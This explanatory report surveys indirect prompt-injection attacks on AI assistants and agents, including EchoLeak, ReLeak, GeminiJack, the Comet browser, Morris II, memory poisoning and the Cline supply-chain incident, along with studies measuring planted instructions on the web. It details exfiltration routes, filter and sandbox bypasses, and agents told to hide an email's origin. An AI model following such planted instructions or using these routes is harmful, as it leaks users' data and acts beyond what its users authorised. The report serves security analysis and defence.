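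Aim had considered a more technical method, swapping or adding a few characters in a text. This changes the text's embedding a great deal, but a language model can probably still read it. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, such changes cut the similarity between a text and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Two texts, one about greeting cards and the other about the philosophy of science, scored higher than that. But Aim did not know which embedding model Copilot used, and the plain headings were enough. Ravia reports that Copilot fetched the email for questions on various topics, but does not say how often.

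By this point the model's input could contain the stranger's email, the employee's private files and the conversation so far. The planted instruction told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in that input. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside an organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. It is a form of the confused deputy problem, because the stranger exploited Copilot's access to files the stranger had no right to read.

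Aim still needed a way to send the data out. Anna's assistant could send email, but Copilot could not, so Aim used web links. A web address can carry extra text at its end, and whoever runs the server sees that text whenever someone requests the page. The planted instruction had the model write a link to the attacker's server with the stolen data attached. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.

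A link works only if someone clicks it, but browsers load images automatically, and the filter had the same gap for images. The last obstacle was that the Copilot page could load images only from a list of approved sites, most of them Microsoft's own. Aim searched these sites for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, required the victim to accept an invitation first, but one in Teams required nothing from the victim. The browser requested an image from Teams, Teams requested it from the attacker's server, and the second request carried the stolen data. The email also told its reader not to mention the email, citing compliance, so Copilot's answer did not reveal the source of the broken image.

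### What Microsoft repaired

Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the unusual links and embedded images from outside content, and that organisations can restrict its use of external messages. Stripping links closes one route for sending data out. The restriction keeps some untrusted content away from the model, but it also means that answers miss useful emails. Neither measure changes how the model responds to a planted instruction it has read.

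Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, according to Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to know, but nobody outside the company can check. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. These scores describe how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how bad the result would be, not whether anyone has done so.

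Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first practical attack on a language-model application that criminals could use. Willison (2025) considered it less novel, calling it an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, where the model reads private data and puts it into a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack of this kind on Copilot, in which an email made the assistant search a user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using characters the user could not see. The user had to click the link, and EchoLeak's main advance was to remove that step. A researcher found the earlier flaw in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

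If the 2025 repair had made Copilot much less likely to obey strangers, the same approach should have become hard to repeat. The team that found EchoLeak tested this. Cato Networks had bought Aim in September 2025, and on 3 December 2026 Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three new zero-click chains by which an email could make Copilot leak data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the three ways out:

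- Copilot put confidential text into the address of an image, which Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched, passing the text to the researchers' server. Microsoft patched this on 15 November.
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a similar address, and a Microsoft background service opened the address. Microsoft patched this on 11 November.
- Copilot ran a small program in its code interpreter, which is supposed to have no connection to the internet. The researchers got round the restriction and sent the data out directly. Microsoft patched this on 17 September.

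Microsoft's XPIA protections failed again. Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed it when the email presented it as a routine business requirement, according to the Cato report quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. The headline is misleading, because the "hackers" were Cato's researchers, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

ReLeak is good evidence that the EchoLeak repair was narrow. Bing was already on the list of approved image sites that Ravia published in 2025, so closing the route through Teams seems to have left a comparable one open through Bing. The refusal of the direct instruction is weaker evidence of progress than it may appear, because Microsoft's classifiers were already designed in 2025 to catch blunt attacks. The refusal also fits Ye and colleagues' view that models resist mostly by recognising familiar attacks.

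The later attack may still have taken more work. Cato used AI agents to generate and test its malicious prompts, whereas Ravia describes getting past the 2025 classifiers just by rephrasing an email. But automation takes little effort, so its use does not prove that the attack had become harder.

Other teams found different ways to extract data from Copilot in the months before ReLeak. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) reported a flaw called SearchLeak, in which the planted instruction was inside a link to one of Microsoft's own domains. The victim had to click the link, but tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to block it because it led to Microsoft. In August 2026, researchers made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out a password, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*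 (2026).

### The same kind of leak in other assistants

In June 2025 Noma Security reported a similar flaw, GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, which companies use to search their email, calendars and documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* explains that an attacker could plant an instruction in any of these sources. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*, the attacker only had to send an employee a document, invitation or email. When an employee's later search brought up the instruction, an image request would send the results to the attacker, much as in EchoLeak.

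Noma called GeminiJack an architectural weakness, meaning that it came from how the system combined outside content with private data. Google and Noma had resolved it by November 2025. But Google had not disclosed the technical details when SC Media covered the case, so customers could not tell whether Google had separated the two kinds of content or just blocked the image request.

ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, was harder for a victim's employer to notice than EchoLeak. Deep Research can spend several minutes searching the web and a connected Gmail account to write a report. Hidden text in an email instructed it to collect sensitive information from the inbox and visit a web address containing that information. The final request came from OpenAI's servers, whereas in EchoLeak the victim's browser started it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM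 Agent Systems* points out that monitoring software on the user's computer or the company's network might therefore record nothing. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. Any assurance that nobody exploited such a flaw is also weaker, because only the provider has the relevant records.

Vendors do not always act so quickly. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (August 2026) reported that xAI's assistant could be made to leak users' full chat histories. SC Media noted that the assistant was still leaking data although xAI had known about the problem since June.

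### From leaking data to taking action

A planted instruction can do more when the assistant has more tools. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed this with Google's Gemini, which can read a user's calendar, open web pages and apps, and control devices connected to Google Home. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. Nothing happens until the victim asks Gemini about the day's meetings. Gemini then fetches the calendar, and the title enters the model's input along with the other events.

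Some of the titles told Gemini to wait until the user wrote something like "thanks" before acting. The harmful action then followed a new message from the user, which probably made it seem more like the user's request. Other titles imitated the markers that close the list of events and stated that the user had asked Gemini to behave in a new way. Ye and colleagues later measured this weakness.

The researchers used these methods to make Gemini open web addresses, start the video-calling app Zoom, and operate lights, a boiler and window shutters in a home. Gemini could launch apps only on Android phones, where the operating system gave it permission. The consequences of an injection therefore depended on the victim's phone and household devices as well as on the model.

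Google's response included more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to catch planted instructions. The confirmation requests limit what Gemini can do after it has started following a planted instruction, while the classifiers are meant to keep the instruction from reaching it. Together with the training that Gavish describes, these measures did more than block one route for sending data out, but they do not guarantee that a differently worded invitation would fail.

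AI browsers present a larger problem, because they can act on any website where the user is logged in. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, published *Agentic Browser Security*, which demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's browser, Comet. The researchers hid an instruction in a comment on the discussion site Reddit and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet opened the user's Perplexity account to find the email address, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who saw the reply could then have taken over the Perplexity account.

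Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading another, so a malicious Reddit comment could not have opened Gmail by itself. That protection did not apply here because Comet was using the user's own access to both sites. Perplexity changed Comet after Brave's report, but Brave found the first fix incomplete and said after publication that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. In October, Brave made Comet obey text in a screenshot that was too faint for a person to notice, which a filter for hidden text in a page's code would not catch.

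OpenAI released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, that same month, and within about a day testers had made it follow instructions in a Google document. It printed a phrase they had chosen instead of summarising the document. This did no harm, but it showed that Atlas could treat text in a document as a request from its user. The resignation email in OpenAI's later test showed how the same mistake could cause harm. Among these cases, OpenAI's training against such attacks is the most direct attempt to make the model less likely to obey them.

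Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome.

An attacker can do still more with an agent that can run programs. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs tested the Gmail connection of Manus, a general-purpose agent. Manus recognised an ordinary planted instruction and warned its owner, but the researchers noticed that it had started to follow the instruction and stopped only when a security mechanism flagged the action as dangerous. They then disguised a small, harmless program in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the program on its server while decoding the text and warned the owner afterwards.

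The vendor has since blocked that technique. The first test matters more, because a log would have recorded a successful defence even though Manus had not ignored the instruction. The user's safety depended on a second mechanism recognising the danger in time.

### Instructions that last and spread

Most of these attacks end with the conversation. Some assistants, however, keep notes about their users and add these notes to the model's input in later conversations. If an attacker plants an instruction in this memory, it continues to work after the user closes the page or deletes the email.

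In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT's Mac app save an instruction to its memory. Because the instruction stayed in memory, the app sent a copy of the user's conversations to Rehberger's server from then on. OpenAI blocked the route the app used to send the conversations, but untrusted content could still make ChatGPT store new memories.

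Varonis, a data security company, combined memory poisoning with malicious links in CoSnitch, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported the attack in August 2026, after Microsoft had patched it on its servers. Some companies have planted false memories to promote their own products rather than to steal anything.

An attacker with a live connection to an assistant can change plans during the attack, which a stored instruction doesn't allow. Rubrik, another security company, opened such a connection with ChatMate, an attack described in HeadTopics' Japanese news report *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*. When the victim uploaded a document to Microsoft 365 Copilot, hidden instructions in it made Copilot break out of the closed environment in which it runs code and open a two-way channel to the attacker. In a demonstration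 of about 35 seconds, the attacker typed requests for documents containing passwords and for summaries of private meetings, and the victim's Copilot answered them. The victim saw only a harmless reply about the document.

Copilot's environment could not reach the internet, but the machine running it could, and a conventional software bug let the researchers break out of the environment into that machine. Rubrik reported the bug in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it by April and paid a $48,000 reward. As with EchoLeak, a planted instruction started the attack, but the damage depended on an ordinary software flaw, which can be fixed completely. The patch stops this escape even if Copilot still follows instructions planted in documents.

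*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduced Morris II, an attack that also spreads from one victim to the next. It is named after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The researchers built email assistants on commercial and free models, including Gemini Pro and GPT-4, and gave each assistant a searchable store of past emails. An infected email contained an instruction to copy that same instruction into any reply, along with personal details from other emails. When an assistant retrieved the email to help draft a reply, it followed the instruction. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply, which could infect the next assistant in the same way.

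Morris II could travel inside ordinary replies, which a user might be less likely to notice than the mass forwarding in Greshake and colleagues' earlier test. But its creators ran it only in their own test setting, not against a real product, so no vendor had anything to fix. Whether it could spread in practice would depend on how many people let an assistant send replies they haven't read.

### How single injections become longer attacks

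*The Promptware Kill Chain*, a January 2026 paper whose co-authors include the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that "prompt injection" has become too broad a name for attacks like these. It uses "promptware" for inputs that behave like malicious software when a model processes them. It treats the injection as only the first of seven stages in a "kill chain", a military term that security analysts use for the sequence of steps an attacker has to complete. The table gives examples of these stages from the cases above.

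| Stage | What the attacker gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A planted instruction enters the model's input | Copilot retrieves the EchoLeak email |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its rules or training should prevent | A calendar invitation claims to state the user's wishes |
| Reconnaissance | Knowledge of the data, contacts and tools within reach | Greshake and colleagues' mock assistant reads the address book |
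| Persistence | The instruction survives the conversation | ChatGPT saves it to memory |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new orders | ChatMate opens a two-way channel |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other systems or people | Morris II copies itself into replies |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Copilot leaks a file; Gemini opens the shutters |

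The paper does not claim that every attack fits these stages or that the boundaries between them are sharp. EchoLeak, for example, went from access to theft without saving anything to memory or spreading to other users. The stages are most useful for judging fixes. OpenAI's change to the Mac app blocked the final stage but left persistence possible, while Microsoft's ChatMate patch removed the means of command and control. Only measures that act on the first two stages, such as better training or classifiers, make the model less likely to follow injected instructions.

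Comparing these attacks to malicious software can also make them sound more reliable than they are. Planted instructions work less consistently than conventional malware, which usually does the same thing each time it runs on the same system. If an attack needed five steps and each worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the attack would succeed only about a third of the time. Persistence improves those odds, because an instruction stored in an assistant's memory can take effect in any later conversation without further effort from the attacker.

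## How common are planted instructions in what assistants read?

Planted instructions are rare on the public web and mostly crude, and website owners wrote many of them to keep AI systems away from their content. The largest count, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), found them on about one page in 124,000. Such searches cannot reach private email and shared documents, which were used to deliver the instructions in EchoLeak, GeminiJack and ShadowLeak.

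### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a free archive of public web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, a host being roughly one website. Running a language model over so many pages would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers searched for telltale phrases instead. They collected phrases from research papers, security reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to catch variants. For example, they replaced "ignore" with "forget" and "instructions" with "commands". The final list had 3,963 phrases.

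The search returned 27,860 matches, which two reviewers checked. They grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position, so that one decision could cover a group. They also opened representative pages in a browser. A match counted if the text served as an instruction to an AI system, but not if the page only quoted or explained such an instruction. The reviewers confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

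That is about eight pages in a million, but assistants do not open pages at random. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply among sites ranked below 100,000. Even some popular sites for job listings, shopping and web hosting had elevated rates, while banking and air travel sites had low ones. An agent that searches for jobs will therefore probably encounter more planted instructions than one that books flights.

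To collect more examples, the researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, and confirmed another 3,312 instances. They searched only for pages that matched their phrases, so these instances can't be used to estimate how common planted instructions are. The combined collection has 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

Page counts and host counts can both mislead. One template, which asks for a story on a given topic, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, which tells the model to return a fixed piece of text forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half the hosts in the combined collection. Its 1,023 instances nearly match the 1,022 that the researchers found in one unusual technical field, X-LLM, so a single operator or piece of software may be responsible for half the hosts.

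### Telling attacks from articles about attacks

Most of the phrases that identify a planted instruction also appear in writing about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their Common Crawl matches as harmless, and the share was about 70% among matches outside HTTP headers. Headers are short technical notes that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers do not display. The researchers accepted every match in a header because nobody publishes tutorials there.

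Google ran into the same problem in a scan it published in April 2026. Its threat intelligence researchers also used Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages, and found that a simple search mostly returned research papers, educational posts and security articles. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the document's narrative, and people reviewed the results.

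In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint explains that the same words may be a command in an invisible part of a page or a quotation in a labelled example. Sewani says a reviewer has to check whether someone hid the text and whether it gives an AI a command or quotes one, which is hard to do at scale.

These cues don't settle every case. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with instructions for AI agents to treat the article as educational, not to follow the commands it quotes and not to open certain links. These are real commands from someone with no authority over the agents, but they are meant to protect the reader. A filter that looked only for instructions addressed to AI would flag them, and an agent that ignored all such instructions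 would miss the warning.

### Who wrote them, and why

Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had placed 80.6% of the instances in the Common Crawl data themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that other people post on a platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. The remaining 1.8%, only 220 instances on 127 pages, were in comments on forums, blogs and similar pages, but Common Crawl holds little social media. Comments let a stranger reach users through a site they trust, and Brave used one in its attack on the Comet browser.

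The researchers sorted the combined collection by aim. One instance can have several aims, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical instruction, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers, or repeat a word endlessly |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse it |
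| Expose bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a given phrase in the reply |
| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 | Write only positive reviews |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues class protection and bot detection as defensive, and disruption as offensive. The offensive label is doubtful in many cases, since at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts in the collection must contain both disruptive and protective instructions. In one example from the paper, a site owner tells the model to return random numbers and then declares that any company training on the site gives up its own intellectual property. The owner seems to want to spoil the data for AI developers and to have little interest in harming a person who asks for a summary, though that person may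 still get a useless one.

Some job adverts try to detect bots by telling any AI that drafts an application to begin by admitting that it is a bot, and asking human readers to ignore the request. An applicant who sends the draft without reading it reveals that an AI wrote it. Among the harmful instructions, 157 instances contained commands to damage a system, for example by deleting files or database tables. Attempts to steal data made up less than 0.1% of the collection, although that is the aim of most demonstrations on commercial assistants.

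The wording was repetitive. The researchers reduced the collection to 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the instances, and 99% of the instances were attempts to replace the model's task outright. Filters could exploit this repetition, but it came partly from the search method. Most of the search phrases told a model to drop its instructions, so the search would mostly find text of that kind.

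About 87% of the instances were hidden from human readers. Most of these were in places that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments in the page's code, and data meant for search engines. Of the 4,608 instances in the ordinary body of a page, styling hid 2,703, 236 were visible, and most of the rest had disappeared by the time the researchers checked in January 2026. The most common way to hide text was to give it a colour similar to the background's. The researchers counted any contrast below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text, so some of this text may be faint rather than invisible.

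### How often models obeyed them

A planted instruction does no harm if models ignore it, so Khodayari and colleagues tested whether they do. They picked 100 different instructions at random, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received each page once in each of four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every response to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction and whether it had pointed it out.

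| Form of the page | What the model received | Obeyed, all 13 models | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The page's code, including styling and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | Everything the server sent, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

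On plain text, the three smallest models obeyed 8.0% of the time, the highest rate of all, and the other groups obeyed 2.4–3.4% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that the page's code shows the model that a passage is hidden, whereas in plain text the passage looks like any other sentence. Anna's email program removed the same kind of clue when it discarded the white color and passed on the words.

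Many of the failures on HTML and raw responses happened because the page was too long for the model. Failures lower the rate at which models obey planted instructions, but they do not explain the whole difference, since excluding them would raise the HTML rate only to about 1.4%. Length could also matter because the planted instruction is a smaller part of a longer input, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of the code. The plain-text rate may also be too low, because converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and comments, so the model would never have received any instructions planted there.

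The small models were LFM2 2.6B, Qwen3.5 0.8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The medium models were Qwen3.5 9B, 27B and 35B, Step 3.5 Flash and Mistral Small 24B. The large models were gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B. The only closed commercial models were ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They followed planted instructions in five of their 800 combined trials, too few to estimate a rate for either. The experiment included no models from Anthropic or Google. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

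Current commercial models would probably obey these texts even less often, since developers train them against blunt commands to drop a task. They might still obey better-written instructions, such as the attacks that CAISI's testers tailored to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but most of the texts on these web pages were less elaborate. The models in the experiment also had no tools. They could produce a bad summary, but the trials do not show whether an agent would have sent an email or made a payment.

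The two closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of trials, and the small models did so in 4.8%. In six trials, a model identified the instruction and followed it anyway, once by switching to German.

At the average plain-text rate, an assistant that opened random pages would find planted instructions on about eight in every million and obey perhaps one instruction per three million pages. Following most of these instructions would produce nonsense at worst.

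### Whether the number is growing

Google repeated its scan on several snapshots and found 32% more detections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. This is the best evidence of growth because the method stayed the same, but Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl's snapshots also differ in size, and Google does not mention adjusting for this in its post.

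The malicious category covers attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google's other categories are pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, promotion in search results, and efforts to keep AI agents away. One site in the last group tried to lure agents to a second page that never stops loading, which would waste their time and their operators' money.

Google judged the malicious examples unsophisticated. Many seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025. However, the first step of the scan looked for popular phrases, so it would have missed any attacker skilled enough to avoid them. Google acknowledges that it may have missed uncommon wording.

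Khodayari and colleagues instead looked at how old the planted instructions were. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 65.8% already contained a planted instruction then. Many existing examples are therefore old, but the figure can't be used to measure growth, because the researchers started from pages that still had an instruction in October 2025 and left out those whose owners had removed theirs. Removal seems to be common, since about a third of the instructions in page bodies had disappeared by January 2026, some of them along with expired job listings.

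### What security companies report

Unit 42 and Forcepoint describe a more dangerous web than the two large scans do. Both companies sell protection against these attacks and end their reports by recommending their own products. This is a reason to look closely at how they interpret the pages they found, though not to doubt that the pages exist.

Unit 42 described 12 cases from its own monitoring data, including a page meant to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal, another meant to make it buy running shoes, and an advert with text addressed to an AI reviewer. The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), destruction of data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Without a total, these shares do not show how common such attempts are. Visible text accounted for 37.8% of the delivery methods, far more than in the academic collection, so the two samples evidently contain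 different kinds of pages.

The report grades each case by what the person who planted the instruction wanted, because defenders have little information on which techniques succeed. A hidden line that tells an AI to delete its database is therefore graded "critical", although few agents that read web pages have a database to delete. The grade describes the worst result if the instruction succeeded, and readers could easily mistake it for a measure of risk.

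Sewani describes ten cases, including requests for secret keys, a command to delete backups and a donation scam. A separate Forcepoint page calls them "working attacks", but the evidence is only text on web pages, and nothing shows that any model obeyed it. Some cases also have more innocent explanations. One request for a secret key tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the term in hacking games for the secret players have to find, so its author may have wanted to stop players from using an AI to solve the puzzle. Another page claims that copyright forbids an answer and asks for a poem about corn, which looks more like the work of an annoyed site owner than a criminal.

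The two companies' lists also overlap. Both include the $5,000 PayPal page, and a request to print "cabbage" five million times appears in both Unit 42's report and Khodayari and colleagues' paper. Repeated reports of the same pages are not evidence of a larger problem. Sewani takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tools, but people copying a joke or a protest from one another would produce the same pattern, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security compared the Google and Forcepoint reports in *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* and concluded that neither team had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

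### Links, tools and skills

Planted instructions also reach assistants by routes that a search of web pages largely misses. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to write to assistants' memories. Each button is a link that opens an assistant with a request already filled in. The reader expects a summary, but the request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools make them easy to create.

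The text arrives as part of the user's own request because the user clicked the link. The assistant has less reason to distrust it than it would a paragraph on a web page, and role tags don't help. The text also need not contain any of the usual giveaway phrases, since asking an assistant to remember something is an ordinary request. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the result as permanently skewed recommendations. Microsoft is more careful and says that the prompts "attempt" to reach the memory. The involvement of 31 companies is evidence of commercial interest in the method, but it does not show how many assistants stored the message.

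Developers encounter planted instructions in the components they give their agents. These components include agent skills and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a package with a file of instructions and accompanying scripts. Ox Security, which sells software security tools, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, agent skills, and ordinary JavaScript and Python packages.

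Infosecurity Magazine reports that Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning, which usually means planting instructions in a tool's description, in 22% of flagged MCP servers and 26% of flagged skills. These are shares of the components that already looked suspicious, not of all servers and skills. Code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads a component, a standard sign of malicious software, appeared in 16% of the flagged servers and none of the flagged skills. A security check that looks only for such code would therefore miss a skill whose written instructions are harmful. Ox also found that 44% of the flagged skills contained instructions for agents to send data out.

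Skills make classification harder. A command in a web page is suspicious in itself, but a skill consists of commands that an agent is supposed to follow. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) therefore defines prompt injection in a skill as hidden or deceptive instructions outside the skill's stated purpose, and looks for them with language models and fixed rules. Whether an instruction falls outside the stated purpose is partly a matter of opinion. For example, a skill for writing reports might upload each draft to the skill author's server, either to back it up or to steal it.

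Headline figures in this area deserve particular caution. Snyk (2026), another security company, announced finding prompt injection in 36% of agent skills, but its article gives almost the same figure, 36.82% of 3,984 skills, for skills with any kind of security flaw.

### What the searches miss

Searches that start from familiar phrases miss any attack that avoids them. The EchoLeak email, which read like ordinary office mail, would probably not have matched any of the 3,963 phrases. Khodayari and colleagues note that their method can also miss instructions in other languages, in disguised text and in images, and they call their count a lower bound for explicit, text-based instructions. The number of missed instructions is unknown, but they are likely to include the more skilful attacks.

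Some pages never show the planted instruction to a search engine or archive, because a website can recognise an AI agent and send it a different page from the one other visitors see. This is called cloaking. Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, which excludes most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X. Google has set social media aside for a separate study.

The largest gap in the data is private email, calendars and company documents. An attacker who wants one company's files has no reason to plant instructions on a public page and wait, because an email goes straight to the target. Outsiders cannot search these private accounts, so any count would have to come from the companies that run or protect them.

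Even a complete count of planted instructions would not show how many attacks succeeded. A crawler can record that a page contained an instruction for agents to send $5,000, but the evidence that an agent paid would be in a bank statement or the logs of the company that ran the agent.

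## Which attacks have caused real harm?

Planted instructions have helped outsiders take cryptocurrency and, almost certainly, publish an unauthorised version of a popular coding tool. But few cases are well documented, and in several of those the damage was small or the AI's part in it is uncertain. An attack counts as effective if the victim's system followed the planted instructions, even if the damage was small. When an agent destroys data without a planted instruction, that is a different kind of failure because no attacker is directing it.

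| Case | What the planted text asked for | Outcome | Still unproven | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Delete the user's files and cloud resources | A coding error stopped it | Whether the error was deliberate | Attempt |
| Nx, August 2025 | List files likely to hold passwords or cryptocurrency | Malware published victims' secrets online | How much the AI tools contributed | Probably effective |
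| Cline, January–February 2026 | Install a "helper" package | A thief obtained a publishing key and released an altered version | Claude's own record of obeying | Effective, on strong indirect evidence |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Transfer cryptocurrency | The wallet lost $150,000–200,000, most of which came back | The exact wording, and who bore the loss | Effective |
| Instruction file in a Downloads folder, reported October 2026 | Install malware and send out login details | A security company stopped it early | How far the customer's agent got | Unclear |

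### How a bug report led to an unauthorised release of Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with about five million installs. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, a website where anyone with a free account can report a bug by opening an "issue". In December 2025 they set up an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude read each new issue and drafted a first response. According to Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026, *Post-mortem*), the job let Claude run commands on a temporary machine no matter who had written the issue.

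Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness later that month and describes it in *Clinejection* (2026). Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used archived GitHub records and an AI investigation tool to find the issue that probably started the attack. Together, the three accounts suggest this sequence:

1. On 28 January 2026, someone opened an issue from an account whose name imitated one of GitHub's own services. The title mentioned a performance problem and then told the AI to install a helper package before continuing its work.
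2. The automated job copied the title into its request to Claude, and Claude installed the package.
3. Installing a package can run a script automatically. This one fetched further commands from a page the attacker controlled, so Claude had no chance to inspect them.
4. The temporary machine could not change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker's program filled the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which made GitHub discard the genuine files, and put altered ones in their place.
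5. The nightly job loaded the altered files, which copied the keys that Cline used to publish its software.
6. On 17 February, someone used one of these keys to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent.

The evidence is strongest for the first and last steps of this sequence. Bargury recovered the text of the deleted issue, and Cline confirms the unauthorised release. None of the three accounts includes Claude's log for that issue, and Bargury could not recover the attacker's script. Khan, writing before the release, called the issue job the most obvious way in but said the route was unclear. He had seen nightly jobs fail between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he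 had written himself. Rizwan describes the same route as the cause of the vulnerability but does not say outright that the thief used it. Any other explanation is much less likely because it would have to account for the planted title, the failed jobs and the stolen key separately.

It is also easy to believe that Claude obeyed, because Khan tested this. Claude installed the package in every attempt on his own copy of the project, though he does not say how many he made. Yet the model was Opus 4.5, the most resistant in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. Cline's job inserted the title directly into its own instructions, so Claude received the stranger's words with the same authority as the developers', and no label marked them as untrusted. The request was also ordinary, since coding agents routinely install packages.

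Cline had several chances to prevent the release. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and sent three more messages, but Cline acted only when he published his findings on 9 February. It removed the vulnerable job within half an hour. But while replacing its keys, it deleted the wrong npm key and left the stolen one working. The next day, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they still had working keys. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the keys.

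The altered version was available for about eight hours. It installed software that users had not asked for, but Rizwan reports that the attacker took no user data and that Cline's editor extensions were unaffected. He therefore rates the impact as low, while Bargury considers the breach as severe as such breaches get. Their ratings differ because Rizwan is judging the harm the attacker did, while Bargury is judging the harm the attacker could have done. The same key could have delivered password-stealing malware to everyone who installed the program that day.

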